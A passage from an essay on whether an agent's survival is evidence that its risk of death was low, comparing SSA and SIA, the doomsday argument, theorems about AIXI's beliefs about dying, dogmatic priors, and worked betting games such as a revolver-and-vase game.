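Then the lights come on and you see that your jacket is red. If the coin landed heads, everyone has a red jacket, but if it landed tails, only one person in 1,000,001 does. Under SSA, you should now be almost certain of heads. Under SIA, the new evidence exactly cancels the earlier preference for tails, so the odds are even.

Both rules have awkward consequences. Bostrom's best-known case against SIA is the "presumptuous philosopher", who is so sure of whichever of two cosmological theories predicts more observers that an experiment to decide between them seems unnecessary. SSA requires deciding who belongs to the reference class. One might therefore expect what an agent can infer from its survival to depend on which rule is correct.

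### A model of the Cold War

Whether being alive counts as evidence does not depend on that in a simple model of nuclear war. Suppose there is only one inhabited world. If a cold war occurs there, the risk of nuclear extinction is either high (99%) or low (10%). A cold war either happens or does not, and the four combinations of risk and cold war are equally probable. A billion people live before the time of the cold war, and a billion more live after it unless the species has died out.

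We get six possible histories if we split each of the two cold-war combinations by whether humanity survives. Under SSA, the starting probabilities are the probabilities of the histories, for example 1/4 × 99% = 24.75% for a high-risk world that destroys itself. Under SIA, we multiply each of these by the number of people who ever live in that history, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

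| History | People who ever live | Starting probability under SSA | Starting probability under SIA | Share of people living after a cold war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, cold war, extinction | 1 billion | 24.75% | 14.33% | 0 |
| High risk, cold war, survival | 2 billion | 0.25% | 0.29% | 1/2 |
| Low risk, cold war, extinction | 1 billion | 2.5% | 1.45% | 0 |
| Low risk, cold war, survival | 2 billion | 22.5% | 26.05% | 1/2 |
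| High risk, no cold war | 2 billion | 25% | 28.94% | 0 |
| Low risk, no cold war | 2 billion | 25% | 28.94% | 0 |

Adding up the high-risk rows gives a starting probability of 50% under SSA and 43.6% under SIA. The SIA figure is lower because high-risk worlds tend to have fewer people.

Now you learn that you are living after a cold war. This eliminates every history except the two in which humanity survived one. In both of those, half of all people live afterwards, so being one of them does not change the odds between the two. The odds in favour of low risk are 22.5 to 0.25 under SSA and 26.05 to 0.29 under SIA. Both are 90:1, so the probability of high risk falls to 1/91, or about 1.1%.

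The ratio is the chance of surviving at low risk (90%) divided by the chance of surviving at high risk (1%), so both rules agree with the full likelihood. They would agree for any survival chances, because the remaining histories all have the same total population, so SIA's adjustment for population cancels. SIA changes belief less only because it starts from a lower estimate of the risk.

The lamp puzzle works the same way if each world contains one agent and we count whole agents as observers. The worlds then have equal populations, so both rules give the deadly world a probability of 10.8% after twenty green lights.

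### The doomsday argument

SSA and SIA give different odds when the hypotheses consistent with the evidence have different total populations. Suppose a low-risk world that survives its cold war goes on to have ten billion people in all, while a high-risk world that survives has only two billion because its next crisis destroys it. You know you are among the first billion to live after the cold war. Under SSA, this position has a probability of 1/10 in the low-risk world and 1/2 in the high-risk one, so the odds of low risk to high risk are 22.5 × 1/10 to 0.25 × 1/2, or 18:1. Under SIA, the low-risk world's larger population offsets the lower probability of your position in it, and the odds remain 90:1.

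The reasoning that lowered the odds from 90:1 to 18:1 is, by itself, the doomsday argument. It infers the number of humans who will ever live, N, from one's birth rank, the number of humans born so far. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, put the rank of people alive today at about 50 billion. Under SSA, the probability of having any particular rank is 1/N if N is at least that large. If N is equally likely beforehand to be 100 billion or 10 trillion, a rank of 50 billion favours the smaller total by 100 to 1. SIA multiplies the prior probability of each total by N, which cancels the 1/N and leaves the odds even.

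In *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*, Sober (2003) distinguishes this reasoning, which he calls "Leslie's Wedge", from a related argument by Gott that uses time instead of birth rank. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the present is a random moment in our species' history, there is a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95%, and therefore that humanity will last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Sober objects that both arguments make assumptions about how our observations were sampled, and that these are empirical claims with testable consequences.

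Under the doomsday argument, the forecast for humanity improves the longer it survives, because each new birth raises the latest birth rank and rules out the smallest possible totals for how many humans will ever live. The argument's pessimism comes from finding oneself early in a history that could have been long.

The same effect can arise for a single agent if its reference class consists of moments of experience, which Bostrom came to prefer, instead of whole observers. Suppose the lamp runs for at most 100 steps. The safe world then always contains 100 moments. The moment after the twentieth light is a larger share of the moments in the deadly world, because lives there are usually short. After twenty lights, SSA gives the deadly world a probability of about 31%, compared with 10.8% when we count whole agents. If the lamp can run for 1,000 steps, the figure is about 82%. The agent's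 probability for the deadly world can therefore rise above its prior, although it would have been higher still after the first light. SIA gives 10.8% in each case.

### Who belongs to the reference class

A defender of the no-evidence claim could keep SSA and restrict the reference class to people who live after a cold war. Everyone in that class is a survivor whatever the risk, so finding oneself to be a survivor is no surprise.

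Whether this works depends on how many worlds there are. If there is only one, the class of people who live after a cold war may have no members. The probability that it has any is 1% if the risk is high and 90% if it is low, so the fact that it has some still favours low risk by 90:1. Now suppose there are a great many inhabited worlds, all of which have a cold war and face the same risk. Some people will live after a cold war whether that risk is high or low, so the existence of the class gives its members no evidence about the risk.

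| Rule | Odds on low risk with one world | Odds on low risk with many worlds |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 90:1 | 90:1 |
| SSA, everyone in the reference class | 90:1 | 48:1 |
| SSA, only people living after a cold war | 90:1 | 1:1 |

The 48:1 ratio compares the share of people who live after their world's cold war at low risk with the share at high risk. At high risk, each world has on average a billion people before its cold war and 10 million after, so about 1% of all people live afterwards. At low risk, an average of 900 million people live afterwards, so the share is about 47%.

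The no-evidence claim holds only if the reference class is limited to survivors and there are many worlds, and it is hard to find a reason for limiting the class that way. Doing so leaves out the dead, whose numbers would reveal the risk. If the same class were used for firing squads across a large universe, a surviving prisoner would have to ignore the possibility of having been one of the dead, even though he stood in front of the rifles a minute earlier and belonged to the same group as they did.

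Brewer and colleagues offer a general reason to reject it. They imagine a reasoner, Alice, who was born in Wales and knows nothing else about the relative populations of Wales and the United States. Her data are that someone with all her memories and circumstances exists, and that she is the one selected from the reference class. If each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like Alice, the probability of her data is

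(number of Welsh people × ε) × 1 / (number of people in the reference class)

If the reference class contains everyone in Wales and the United States, the probability of finding oneself Welsh is proportional to the Welsh share of the combined population. A Welsh person who initially considered every share equally probable would therefore raise the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. Wales actually has fewer people, but the same reasoning would lead most people in the two countries towards the truth, because most of them are American.

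Brewer and colleagues call the method Full Indexical Conditioning and hold that the class must be at least as large as the group the question is about. Someone who wants to know what share of British people are Welsh cannot use a class that contains only the Welsh. Likewise, a question about how many people survive a cold war needs a class that includes people who lived before it. Replacing "Welsh people" with "people living after a cold war" in their formula gives odds of 90:1 for one world and 48:1 for many, the same as SSA with everyone in the class.

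Narrowing the class further does not support the no-evidence claim either. If the class contains only Alice, the second factor in the formula is 1, and her data become more probable the more people there are who might have been her. With many worlds, that restores the full 90:1 ratio. This version shows that a smaller class does not always make survival less informative, though Brewer and colleagues reject it because it leads to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusions.

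They also claim that the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions once the class is large enough. They argue that a larger class only multiplies the likelihood by another proportion, such as the share of the world's people who are British, which one can treat as a separate unknown. They leave a formal treatment for later work. In the Cold War model, the choice has some effect because each hypothesis also fixes the extra proportion. Adding a hundred billion earlier people per world to the class raises the odds on low risk from 48:1 to about 89:1. Still, survival is strong evidence of low risk under every such class.

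### Existence as data or as part of the prior

One of Brewer and colleagues' results looks like support for the no-evidence claim. They ask what Alice can learn from her existence about how readily observers arise on habitable planets. If there are N such planets and observers arise on each with probability p, the likelihood is proportional to

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is the probability that observers arise somewhere. With a million planets, this is close to 1 for any p much above one in a million, so Alice can rule out only the smallest values, which would probably have left the universe empty. With a single planet the formula reduces to p, and her existence favours each hypothesis exactly in proportion to the chance it gave her of existing. An agent in one world, with no others to take its place, is in the position of the single planet.

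Alice's survival of a disaster is a different case because the people who died in it also belong to the reference class. Brewer and colleagues consider a worldwide calamity and conclude that surviving it is some evidence that a large proportion of humanity survived.

Brewer and colleagues' treatment of the origin of life suggests a better defence of the no-evidence claim. Life seems to have appeared on Earth within about half a billion years of the planet forming, and researchers have used different likelihoods to infer from this how easily life begins. Brewer and colleagues show that these likelihoods are compatible. The complete likelihood is a product of three factors, which cover the existence of any observers at all, the present date, and the date at which life began. An author may omit the first factor, or the first two, only if the prior already accounts for those facts.

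A survivor may therefore use the survival-conditioned likelihood if its prior already accounts for its survival. Using the full likelihood with that prior would count its survival twice. An agent that first considers the question after twenty steps can easily have such a prior. It might say that the safe and deadly worlds seem equally likely, meaning equally likely given everything it knows, including that it is alive.

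But even odds after twenty steps are right only if the deadly world had a probability of 89% at the start, because that world gave the agent only a 12.2% chance of surviving that long. The agent would need a reason for such pessimism, and a general lack of information is not one. The agent also cannot keep its even odds as it survives longer, because even odds after thirty steps would require a starting probability of 96%, and the same prior cannot be both 89% and 96%. So under this defence, the agent may leave out the steps it had already survived when it formed its opinion, but it must count every step after that.

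## Theorems about AIXI

AIXI fixes its prior before its first step, so it has no earlier survival to exclude from its evidence and must count every step it survives. Its prior covers every world a program could describe. Martin and colleagues prove three theorems about how survival affects AIXI's beliefs.

### AIXI's hypotheses

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines Bayes's rule with a preference for simple explanations. Each of its hypotheses is an environment, and each environment ν starts with the prior weight

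2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. A hypothesis that takes one more bit to write down therefore starts with half the weight. AIXI updates the weights with every percept, averages the predictions of all the environments according to their weights, and takes the action with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards for less. The averaged prediction goes by the Greek letter ξ. No computer could carry out the calculation.

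A program that has predicted every percept so far may run forever without predicting the next one. Wyeth and Hutter explain that no algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses. It therefore uses semimeasures, which are probability assignments whose total may be less than 1. Martin and colleagues call the shortfall at a step the measure loss. Under their definition, which treats missing probability as death, the shortfall in ξ is AIXI's own estimate of its risk of dying. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat semimeasures as mainly a technical device and write that "nothing hinges on the interpretation". Martin and colleagues' conclusions about death do depend on the interpretation, although Leike and Hutter's own results do not.

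Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if its death risk is zero after every history, and risky otherwise. Their Theorem 9 assumes that AIXI is in a safe, computable environment. By a convergence result that goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, the probability AIXI gives to each possible next percept approaches the true one. There are finitely many percepts, so the sum of AIXI's probabilities approaches the sum of the true ones, which is 1. AIXI's estimated death risk therefore approaches its true value, zero. This holds with probability 1, whatever actions AIXI takes.

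### A risky world and its safe copy

Every risky environment has a safe counterpart. In the earlier environment with probabilities of 0.6 for green, 0.3 for red and 0.1 for death, dividing the first two by 0.9 gives 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 1. The result is the normalised environment, in which nobody dies and green is still twice as common as red. If μ is the true environment and μ_norm its normalised copy, then at each step

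μ(next percept) = μ_norm(next percept) × (1 − death risk)

The probability μ assigns to an n-step history is the probability μ_norm assigns to it, multiplied by the chance of survival at each of the n steps. When the risk is constant, μ gives the full likelihood and μ_norm gives the likelihood conditional on survival. An agent that conditions on its survival therefore cannot distinguish a risky environment from its safe copy, whereas AIXI treats the two as competing hypotheses.

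Theorem 10 concerns the odds between these rivals. It assumes that AIXI's hypotheses include both the true risky environment and its normalised copy, and concludes that the odds on the risky one never rise. To prove it, apply Bayes's rule to both and take the ratio, from which the common total cancels. What remains is

new odds on μ = old odds on μ × (1 − death risk)

The odds fall whenever AIXI survives a step that carried some risk, and stay the same when the step was safe. The argument doesn't rely on a limit or a preference for simplicity, so it applies to any Bayesian agent that considers both hypotheses. Martin and colleagues point out that the more danger AIXI survives, the less it behaves like an agent that knows the truth.

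Suppose the risk of death is 10% per step. If the shortest program for the safe copy is b bits longer than the one for the risky environment, AIXI starts with odds of 2^b to 1 on the risky one. Each step it survives multiplies those odds by 0.9. The odds become even when n, the number of steps survived, satisfies 2^b × 0.9^n = 1, which takes about 6.6 steps for each extra bit.

| Extra bits in the safe copy | Starting odds on the risky environment | Steps until the odds are even | Agents in the risky environment who live that long |
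|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 0 | all |
| 1 | 2:1 | 7 | 1 in 2.1 |
| 5 | 32:1 | 33 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 1,024:1 | 66 | 1 in 1,047 |
| 20 | about 1 million to 1 | 132 | 1 in 1.1 million |

The second and last columns nearly match because, as before, surviving for a given time multiplies the odds by the chance of surviving that long. Overcoming one bit therefore takes the time in which half the agents die.

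But AIXI is unlikely to start out as sure of danger as the last row assumes. If a program computes the risky environment, a slightly longer one can compute the safe copy by running the first and dividing by the sum of its probabilities. The extra length is the same for every environment, so it puts a fixed upper limit on b. Sometimes b is negative, as in the lamp puzzle. There, the safe copy of the deadly world shows green for ever, and "show green" is a shorter program than "show green, but stop with probability 0.1 at each step". AIXI therefore starts out favouring the safe world, and if it is in the deadly one, nothing it sees while alive will shift the odds towards danger. Even without a reckless prior, an ordinary preference for simplicity is enough for the too-late claim to hold.

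Theorem 10 compares only two hypotheses. Both can gain weight at the expense of others that predicted the lights badly, and AIXI's overall estimate of its death risk depends on those others too. The remaining theorem is about that overall estimate.

### What happens in the limit

Theorem 11 extends the conclusion of Theorem 9 to risky environments. If the true environment μ is risky and computable, then for any sequence of actions AIXI takes, its estimate of its death risk tends to zero with μ-probability 1. Martin and colleagues say that this happens regardless of the true probability of death.

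Their proof looks at the squared difference, at each step, between the prediction of the normalised copy and the prediction of ξ. They add up the expected values of these squares over all steps, with the expectation taken under μ. No history has a higher probability under μ than under μ_norm, so taking the expectation under μ_norm instead cannot make the sum smaller. And because μ_norm is computable and has no missing probability, Solomonoff's bound applies to it:

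sum under μ ≤ sum under μ_norm ≤ K(μ_norm) × ln 2

An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if the terms tend to zero. AIXI's predictions therefore approach those of the safe copy, in which the death risk is zero.

The phrase "with μ-probability 1" is a problem if the risk of death is constant. At 10% per step, the probability of surviving n steps is 0.9^n, which tends to zero, so nobody lives long enough to have a limiting belief. Wyeth and Hutter show how to make this precise. A semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and endless histories together, in which the shortfall after a finite history is the probability that it ends there. Here the probabilities of the finite histories, 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 and so on, add up to 1, so the endless histories have probability zero. This is true both of the endless lives on which Theorem 11 holds and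 of those on which it fails, so one could say in the same sense that AIXI's estimate tends to 1. Hutter and Muchnik (2004), in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, warn more generally that convergence with probability 1 implies nothing about particular sequences whose probability is zero, which here include every endless life.

The sum under μ has the same weakness. Imagine a stubborn agent in the lamp world that puts its death risk at 10% for ever. The safe copy gives green a probability of 1 and the agent gives it 0.9, so the squared difference is always 0.01. Weighted by the chance that the agent is still alive, the total is

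0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 0.1

This is finite even though the agent learns nothing. The terms shrink only because the agent is less and less likely to be alive.

Under μ_norm there is no such shrinkage. The stubborn agent's total is infinite there, so the bound rules it out, and the bound does say something about AIXI. When the risk is constant, μ_norm gives n-step histories the same probabilities as they have among agents still alive after n steps. So the average squared error among the survivors at step n must tend to zero as n grows. If enough agents start, there will be survivors at any given step, and the proportion of them who put their death risk above 1%, say, tends to zero. This version of the theorem has content because it refers to agents alive at a finite time. It amounts to Theorem 9 applied to the safe copy, together with the fact that survivors of a constant risk see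 what inhabitants of the safe copy would see. (If the risk depends on what the agent has seen, the match is no longer exact, because survivors tend to be those whose histories exposed them to less danger.)

For the lamp, we can also say how long the learning takes. Suppose the program that shows green for ever is 100 bits long. The probability that ξ gives to n green lights is then always at least 2^(−100), the prior weight of the hypothesis that predicted all of them with certainty. Every step at which AIXI puts its death risk at 10% or more multiplies that probability by 0.9 or less, so there can be at most 657 such steps in its whole life. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, prove a general bound from which a similar limit follows. If an agent in an environment that never stops estimates at every step the probability that no next percept will come, the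 expected sum of those estimates is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. The bound applies only to the risk at the next step, and they note that confidence about the whole future can grow more slowly than any computable function.

If the risk of death shrinks quickly enough, some agents live for ever, and Theorem 11 as Martin and colleagues wrote it applies to them. Hutter and Muchnik give an example, for another purpose, in which an event has probability ½n^(−3) at step n. If the event is death, an agent has about a 45% chance of never dying. The true risk in such a world also tends to zero, so AIXI's limiting belief is correct. In general, apart from a set of lives with total probability zero, an agent lives for ever only if the risks it meets add up to a finite total, which means they must tend to zero. Read literally, the theorem therefore never describes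 an agent that ends up wrong about its next step. The agents that are wrong are those at finite times in worlds where the risk persists.

Hutter and Muchnik's example also shows that AIXI's estimate can be too high. AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that behave as before until step n and then stop. Specifying n takes no more than about 2 log₂ n bits, so the estimated risk at step n is at least of the order of 1/n². The estimate tends to zero, but it eventually exceeds a true risk of ½n^(−3) by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n.

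For the same reason, the estimate does not fall at every step. A program that stops at step 1,000,000 can be shorter than one that stops at step 738,214, because a round number is easier to specify. AIXI may therefore estimate a higher risk of death at the millionth step than at many earlier steps. Ebtekar and Cohen call a moment novel if a short program reading the history could recognise it, and prove that an AIXI-like agent always gives some probability to a change for the worse at such moments. AIXI's odds between a risky world and its safe copy still move in only one direction, but its total estimate occasionally rises on the way to zero.

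### The cliff

None of this applies to actions that AIXI avoids. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions: standing still, which always brings another percept, and jumping off a cliff, which brings none. A rival hypothesis makes the same predictions about standing still but predicts that jumpers survive. (The normalisation formula does not supply this rival, because after a jump it divides zero by zero, but any hypothesis in which jumpers survive will do.) If AIXI stands still for a million steps, each step multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by 1, so its beliefs about the cliff do not change.

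Whether AIXI jumps off the cliff depends on its prior, although Martin and colleagues say that it will never jump. Suppose that standing still earns a reward of 0.5 at every step, and that AIXI gives probability p to a jump leading to a reward of 1 at every step forever and probability 1 − p to the jump being fatal. Death has a reward of zero, so the expected reward per step is p for jumping and 0.5 for standing still. If p is 0.6, AIXI jumps at its first opportunity, and if the cliff is fatal, it dies without learning anything. If p is 0.4, it never jumps, and p is still 0.4 after a million steps. Its observations are the same whether the cliff is fatal or harmless, so it never gets evidence about whether it was right to be cautious.

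Martin and colleagues say that AIXI learns that it will live for ever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. It becomes confident that it will survive the actions it takes. It can become confident about a dangerous action only by taking it and surviving, which is possible only if the action is not always fatal. An agent that survives twenty jumps off a cliff, each with a 10% risk of death, becomes more confident that jumping is safe, although the risk has not changed.

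### Priors that never meet a test

Leike and Hutter show how extreme such untested beliefs can be. They take any behaviour π that a program can compute, such as always turning left, and a small number ε. They then define an environment that produces whatever AIXI would normally predict while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. They call this outcome hell. Their "dogmatic prior" combines the hell environment with AIXI's usual mixture of hypotheses in the ratio 1 to ε.

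While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same percepts, so the ratio never changes. The agent always gives probability 1/(1 + ε) to the hell environment. A departure earns nothing if that environment is real and at most 1 if it is not, so its expected value is at most

ε/(1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure leads to hell, so it values a departure at no more than 0.0099, where the best possible life is worth 1. It will keep turning left as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

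Death could replace hell in this construction, because Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying has the same value as entering a state with zero reward for ever. So there is a version of AIXI that is almost certain that every unfamiliar action would kill it, and it keeps that belief for life. Surviving a single unfamiliar action would refute the belief completely. For comparison, suppose an agent starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a world with an unavoidable 10% risk of death per step, over a safe copy of that world. After it survives 44 steps, the odds are even. A weaker belief about death can last indefinitely if it concerns an action the agent never takes.

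This agent is still a legitimate AIXI, since its prior gives every environment positive weight. Program lengths depend on the programming language, and the dogmatic prior corresponds to a language in which ordinary programs need at most seven extra bits when ε is 0.01. Leike and Hutter consider such languages unnatural, but they report that the best-known attempt to define a natural one failed. Their result is consistent with AIXI's success at prediction, because AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly, but not those of behaviour it never tries.

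### What it costs to find out

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, theorists had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but the existence of bad priors refuted this. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more, for example by Thompson sampling, in which it repeatedly samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that explores this way will eventually try a fatal action, such as stepping off a cliff.

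In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that this is unavoidable. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, the value of its behaviour approaches the best value it could still achieve. An agent in an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal once nothing it could do would help.

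Suppose such an agent jumped off ledges five times and then never jumped again. Some computable environment agrees with everything the agent has seen but would give the maximum reward for ever after a sixth jump. The agent would not be optimal in that environment, so it cannot have stopped jumping for good. The same reasoning applies after every later jump. In general, the agent must try every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything Lemma. It assumes that the true environment does not already offer near-maximum rewards for ever, since an agent that had them could safely stop looking for something better.

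If one of these courses of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which tends to zero. At 1% per attempt, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 0.004%. The agent can avoid this only if opportunities for destruction stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, reasoning that anything able to act in the real world can usually find a way to destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time, including the Thompson sampling agent.

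The paper deliberately leaves "destroyed" undefined. Percepts never stop in its environments, so the word has to mean something like zero reward forever, or percepts that no longer depend on the agent's actions. For a reward maximiser, zero reward forever is equivalent to death.

AIXI itself avoids this fate, to the extent that it does, by giving up on exploration. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a prior probability of one half that it gives 0 forever. Future rewards lose a tenth of their value per step. At the first step, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another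 attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying for good. It may miss much larger total rewards as a result, even though the attempt risked only a single step's reward. If a failed attempt meant death, the agent would have reason to stop much sooner.

Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, because agents that keep exploring until they have tested every action that might be fatal are destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An agent's beliefs about such an action must come either from its prior or from taking the action. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out.

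Ebtekar and Cohen use the fear of untried actions as a safeguard. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is large. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from anything new. When its expected reward falls below a threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor, which also explores for it at random intervals. They prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event that a short program can recognise until a mentor has done so. The agent also avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones. It relies on mentors who already avoid fatal actions, rather than learning from its own survival which new actions are fatal.

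### Missing probability as ignorance

The death theorems depend on interpreting missing probability as a chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter think ignorance is an equally natural interpretation. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about their paper, Wyeth writes that the death interpretation has not been sufficiently justified. That interpretation remains common, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also attributes the missing probability to the chance that interaction terminates.

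The locations of the gaps support the objection. AIXI's estimated risk is comparatively high at round-numbered steps because short programs can stop there, although round numbers have nothing to do with danger. AIXI also has no model of the machine that runs it, so there is no particular reason for its hypotheses to stop when that machine breaks.

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating a semimeasure as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In the example where green has probability 0.6 and red 0.3, the missing 0.1 could belong to either light. The probability of green is then between 0.6 and 0.7, and that of red between 0.3 and 0.4. The agent has no belief about where in those ranges they lie. To choose an action, it can assume the worst distribution in the set. If rewards are never negative and zero is possible, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, which has the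 same value as death. AIXI then acts exactly as before, although it no longer has a belief about dying.

If zero is not a possible reward, the pessimistic agent's decisions can depend on whether it interprets the gap as death or ignorance. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a dangerous one gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time. If the gap means death, always choosing the dangerous action is worth 2/3 and the safe one is worth 1. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every later step. Counting those rewards raises the dangerous action's value to 4/3, so the agent prefers it. An agent that mistook a real risk of death for ignorance would therefore choose the action that could kill it.

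The proofs of the three theorems are valid on either reading, but their conclusions mean different things. If the shortfall is ignorance, Theorem 10 means that a hypothesis which sometimes fails to predict loses posterior weight relative to one that always predicts, and Theorem 11 means that AIXI's ignorance about its next percept tends to zero. Neither result is then about mortality, because an agent could have complete predictions and still expect to die, if it imagines death as a percept, such as darkness and zero reward for ever. Such an environment has no missing probability, so it counts as safe under Martin and colleagues' definition, even if the darkness is certain to come.

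But survival counts against these hypotheses too. A world with a 10% chance per step of permanent darkness gives each further lit step a probability of 0.9, so it loses weight relative to a world without darkness at the same rate as before. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their bound holds for any event that never happens in the true environment. If an agent's percepts match those of a world without darkness, the expected total of its next-step estimates of darkness is therefore finite, and the estimates tend to zero. So the effect of survival on AIXI's beliefs about death does not depend on how one interprets the missing probability, as long as some of its hypotheses represent death. The dogmatic prior doesn't depend on that interpretation either, because Leike and Hutter's hell is a stream of zero rewards with no missing probability. An AIXI that treats all missing probability as ignorance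 can still be convinced throughout its life, without any evidence, that departing from its usual policy would kill it.

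## Games that end when the player loses

Surviving lowers AIXI's estimate of its death risk, but this matters in practice only if it changes how an agent acts. In a simple game of chance, one can calculate both what a player should believe after each round and what the player should do.

### The vase game

A revolver has six chambers, with bullets in n of them. The player knows only that n is between 1 and 5. In each round, the player spins the drum and fires at a vase worth V. An empty chamber earns a reward R. A bullet destroys the vase and ends the game. Before any round, the player may stop and keep both the vase and the rewards earned so far.

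Suppose first that the player knows n. The probability of an empty chamber is (6 − n)/6 in every round, so playing until the vase breaks earns on average

R × (6 − n)/6 + R × ((6 − n)/6)² + ... = R(6 − n)/n

The player should play only if this is more than V, which means

n < 6R/(R + V)

The same rule determines whether a single round is worth playing, since the player loses V with probability n/6 and otherwise earns R. Spinning the drum makes every round alike, so a player who knows n should either take the vase at once or keep playing indefinitely.

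With a reward of $10, the average winnings for one to five bullets are $50, $20, $10, $5 and $2. A player who thinks all five numbers equally likely should average these winnings, which gives $17.40, so it is worth risking a $15 vase to play. A player who instead used the average number of bullets, three, would expect to win only $10 and would wrongly refuse.

A defender of the no-evidence claim can argue that nothing the player sees during the game is evidence about n. Anyone still playing after five rounds has seen five empty chambers, so the likelihood of seeing them, given survival, is 1 for every n. The argument applies even if losing isn't fatal, because a player who loses cannot use what the last shot revealed.

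The defender can add that the full likelihood would not help the player, because it moves belief towards a small n whatever the gun contains. If n is small, the player would have carried on anyway, and if it is large, the update encourages the player to carry on when they should stop.

Saying that an update is invalid is a different objection from saying that it is useless. An update is valid if it gives the right probabilities, and useful if it leads to a better decision. Counting empty chambers could therefore be the right way to form a belief even if it never improved a decision.

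### Planning before the first shot

One can test whether the update is valid without assuming anything about whether survival is evidence. Suppose n is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and before the game the player chooses a plan, S, for what to do after one empty chamber. S must be the same for both guns because the player will not be able to tell them apart.

The first chamber is empty and the gun has one bullet with probability 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12. It is empty and the gun has five bullets with probability 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. In the remaining cases the vase breaks and the player gets nothing. If S earns W₁ on average with one bullet and W₅ with five, firing once and then following S earns

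5/12 × (R + W₁) + 1/12 × (R + W₅) = R/2 + 1/2 × (5/6 × W₁ + 1/6 × W₅)

The last bracket is what S would earn in a new game where one bullet was five times as likely as five bullets. So the best plan after an empty chamber is the best plan for a player who starts with 5:1 odds on one bullet. Bayes's rule gives the same odds if the player uses the full likelihood.

| Empty chambers so far | Odds on one bullet against five | Average winnings from playing on (R = $10) | Players with five bullets still in the game |
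|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | $26.00 | all |
| 1 | 5:1 | $42.00 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 25:1 | $48.15 | 1 in 36 |
| 3 | 125:1 | $49.62 | 1 in 216 |

The update is useful as well as valid if the player did not choose to play the early rounds. Suppose the vase is worth $40. At even odds, playing earns $26 on average, so the player should refuse. If someone then forces the player to fire once and the chamber is empty, playing on is worth $42, so the player should continue.

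If 1,200 people go through this, about 600 still have a vase after the forced round, 500 of them with one bullet in the gun and 100 with five. If they all take the vase, they receive a total of $24,000. If they all play on, they earn 500 × $50 + 100 × $2 = $25,200. Those who ignore the fact that they survived the forced round, and so take the vase, give up $2 each on average. After two forced rounds, they would give up about $8. Surviving a forced round can therefore make playing the better choice for someone who was right to refuse before it.

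### Keeping the gun or switching

Survival can also help a player choose between two dangers. Suppose a player has two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. The player picks one at random for a round of Russian roulette, survives, and must then play a second round with either gun.

If surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun you held, you would still think each gun equally likely to be the dangerous one, and would switch for a small payment. Out of 2,000 players, about 1,000 survive the first round, and 999 of those hold the safer gun. About 998 survive the second round if they all keep their guns, but only about two if they all switch. So keeping the gun gives a player roughly an even chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives about one chance in 1,000.

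In the bet, we can judge each rule by how many people it leaves alive, and a bystander could bet on the outcome. This comparison doesn't depend on an intuition about what to believe. Someone who takes survival as given therefore can't answer it by saying that intuitions about probability are unreliable, though they often are, as puzzles such as the Monty Hall problem show.

The defender might instead keep the gun while insisting that survival is no evidence. The choice would then have to be based on something other than the player's probabilities. It would also be odd to treat death as impossible when learning from the last round but possible when choosing a gun for the next. I would call this inconsistent, but showing that it is requires a more general argument than an example with one bet.

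### Dying and losing the power to act

The more general argument replaces any situation in which the agent would die with one in which it continues to exist but can only do nothing. Everything else stays the same, including how good or bad the agent considers the outcome. A powerless agent affects the world exactly as much as a dead one, so every plan has the same expected value in both versions, and the best plan is the same.

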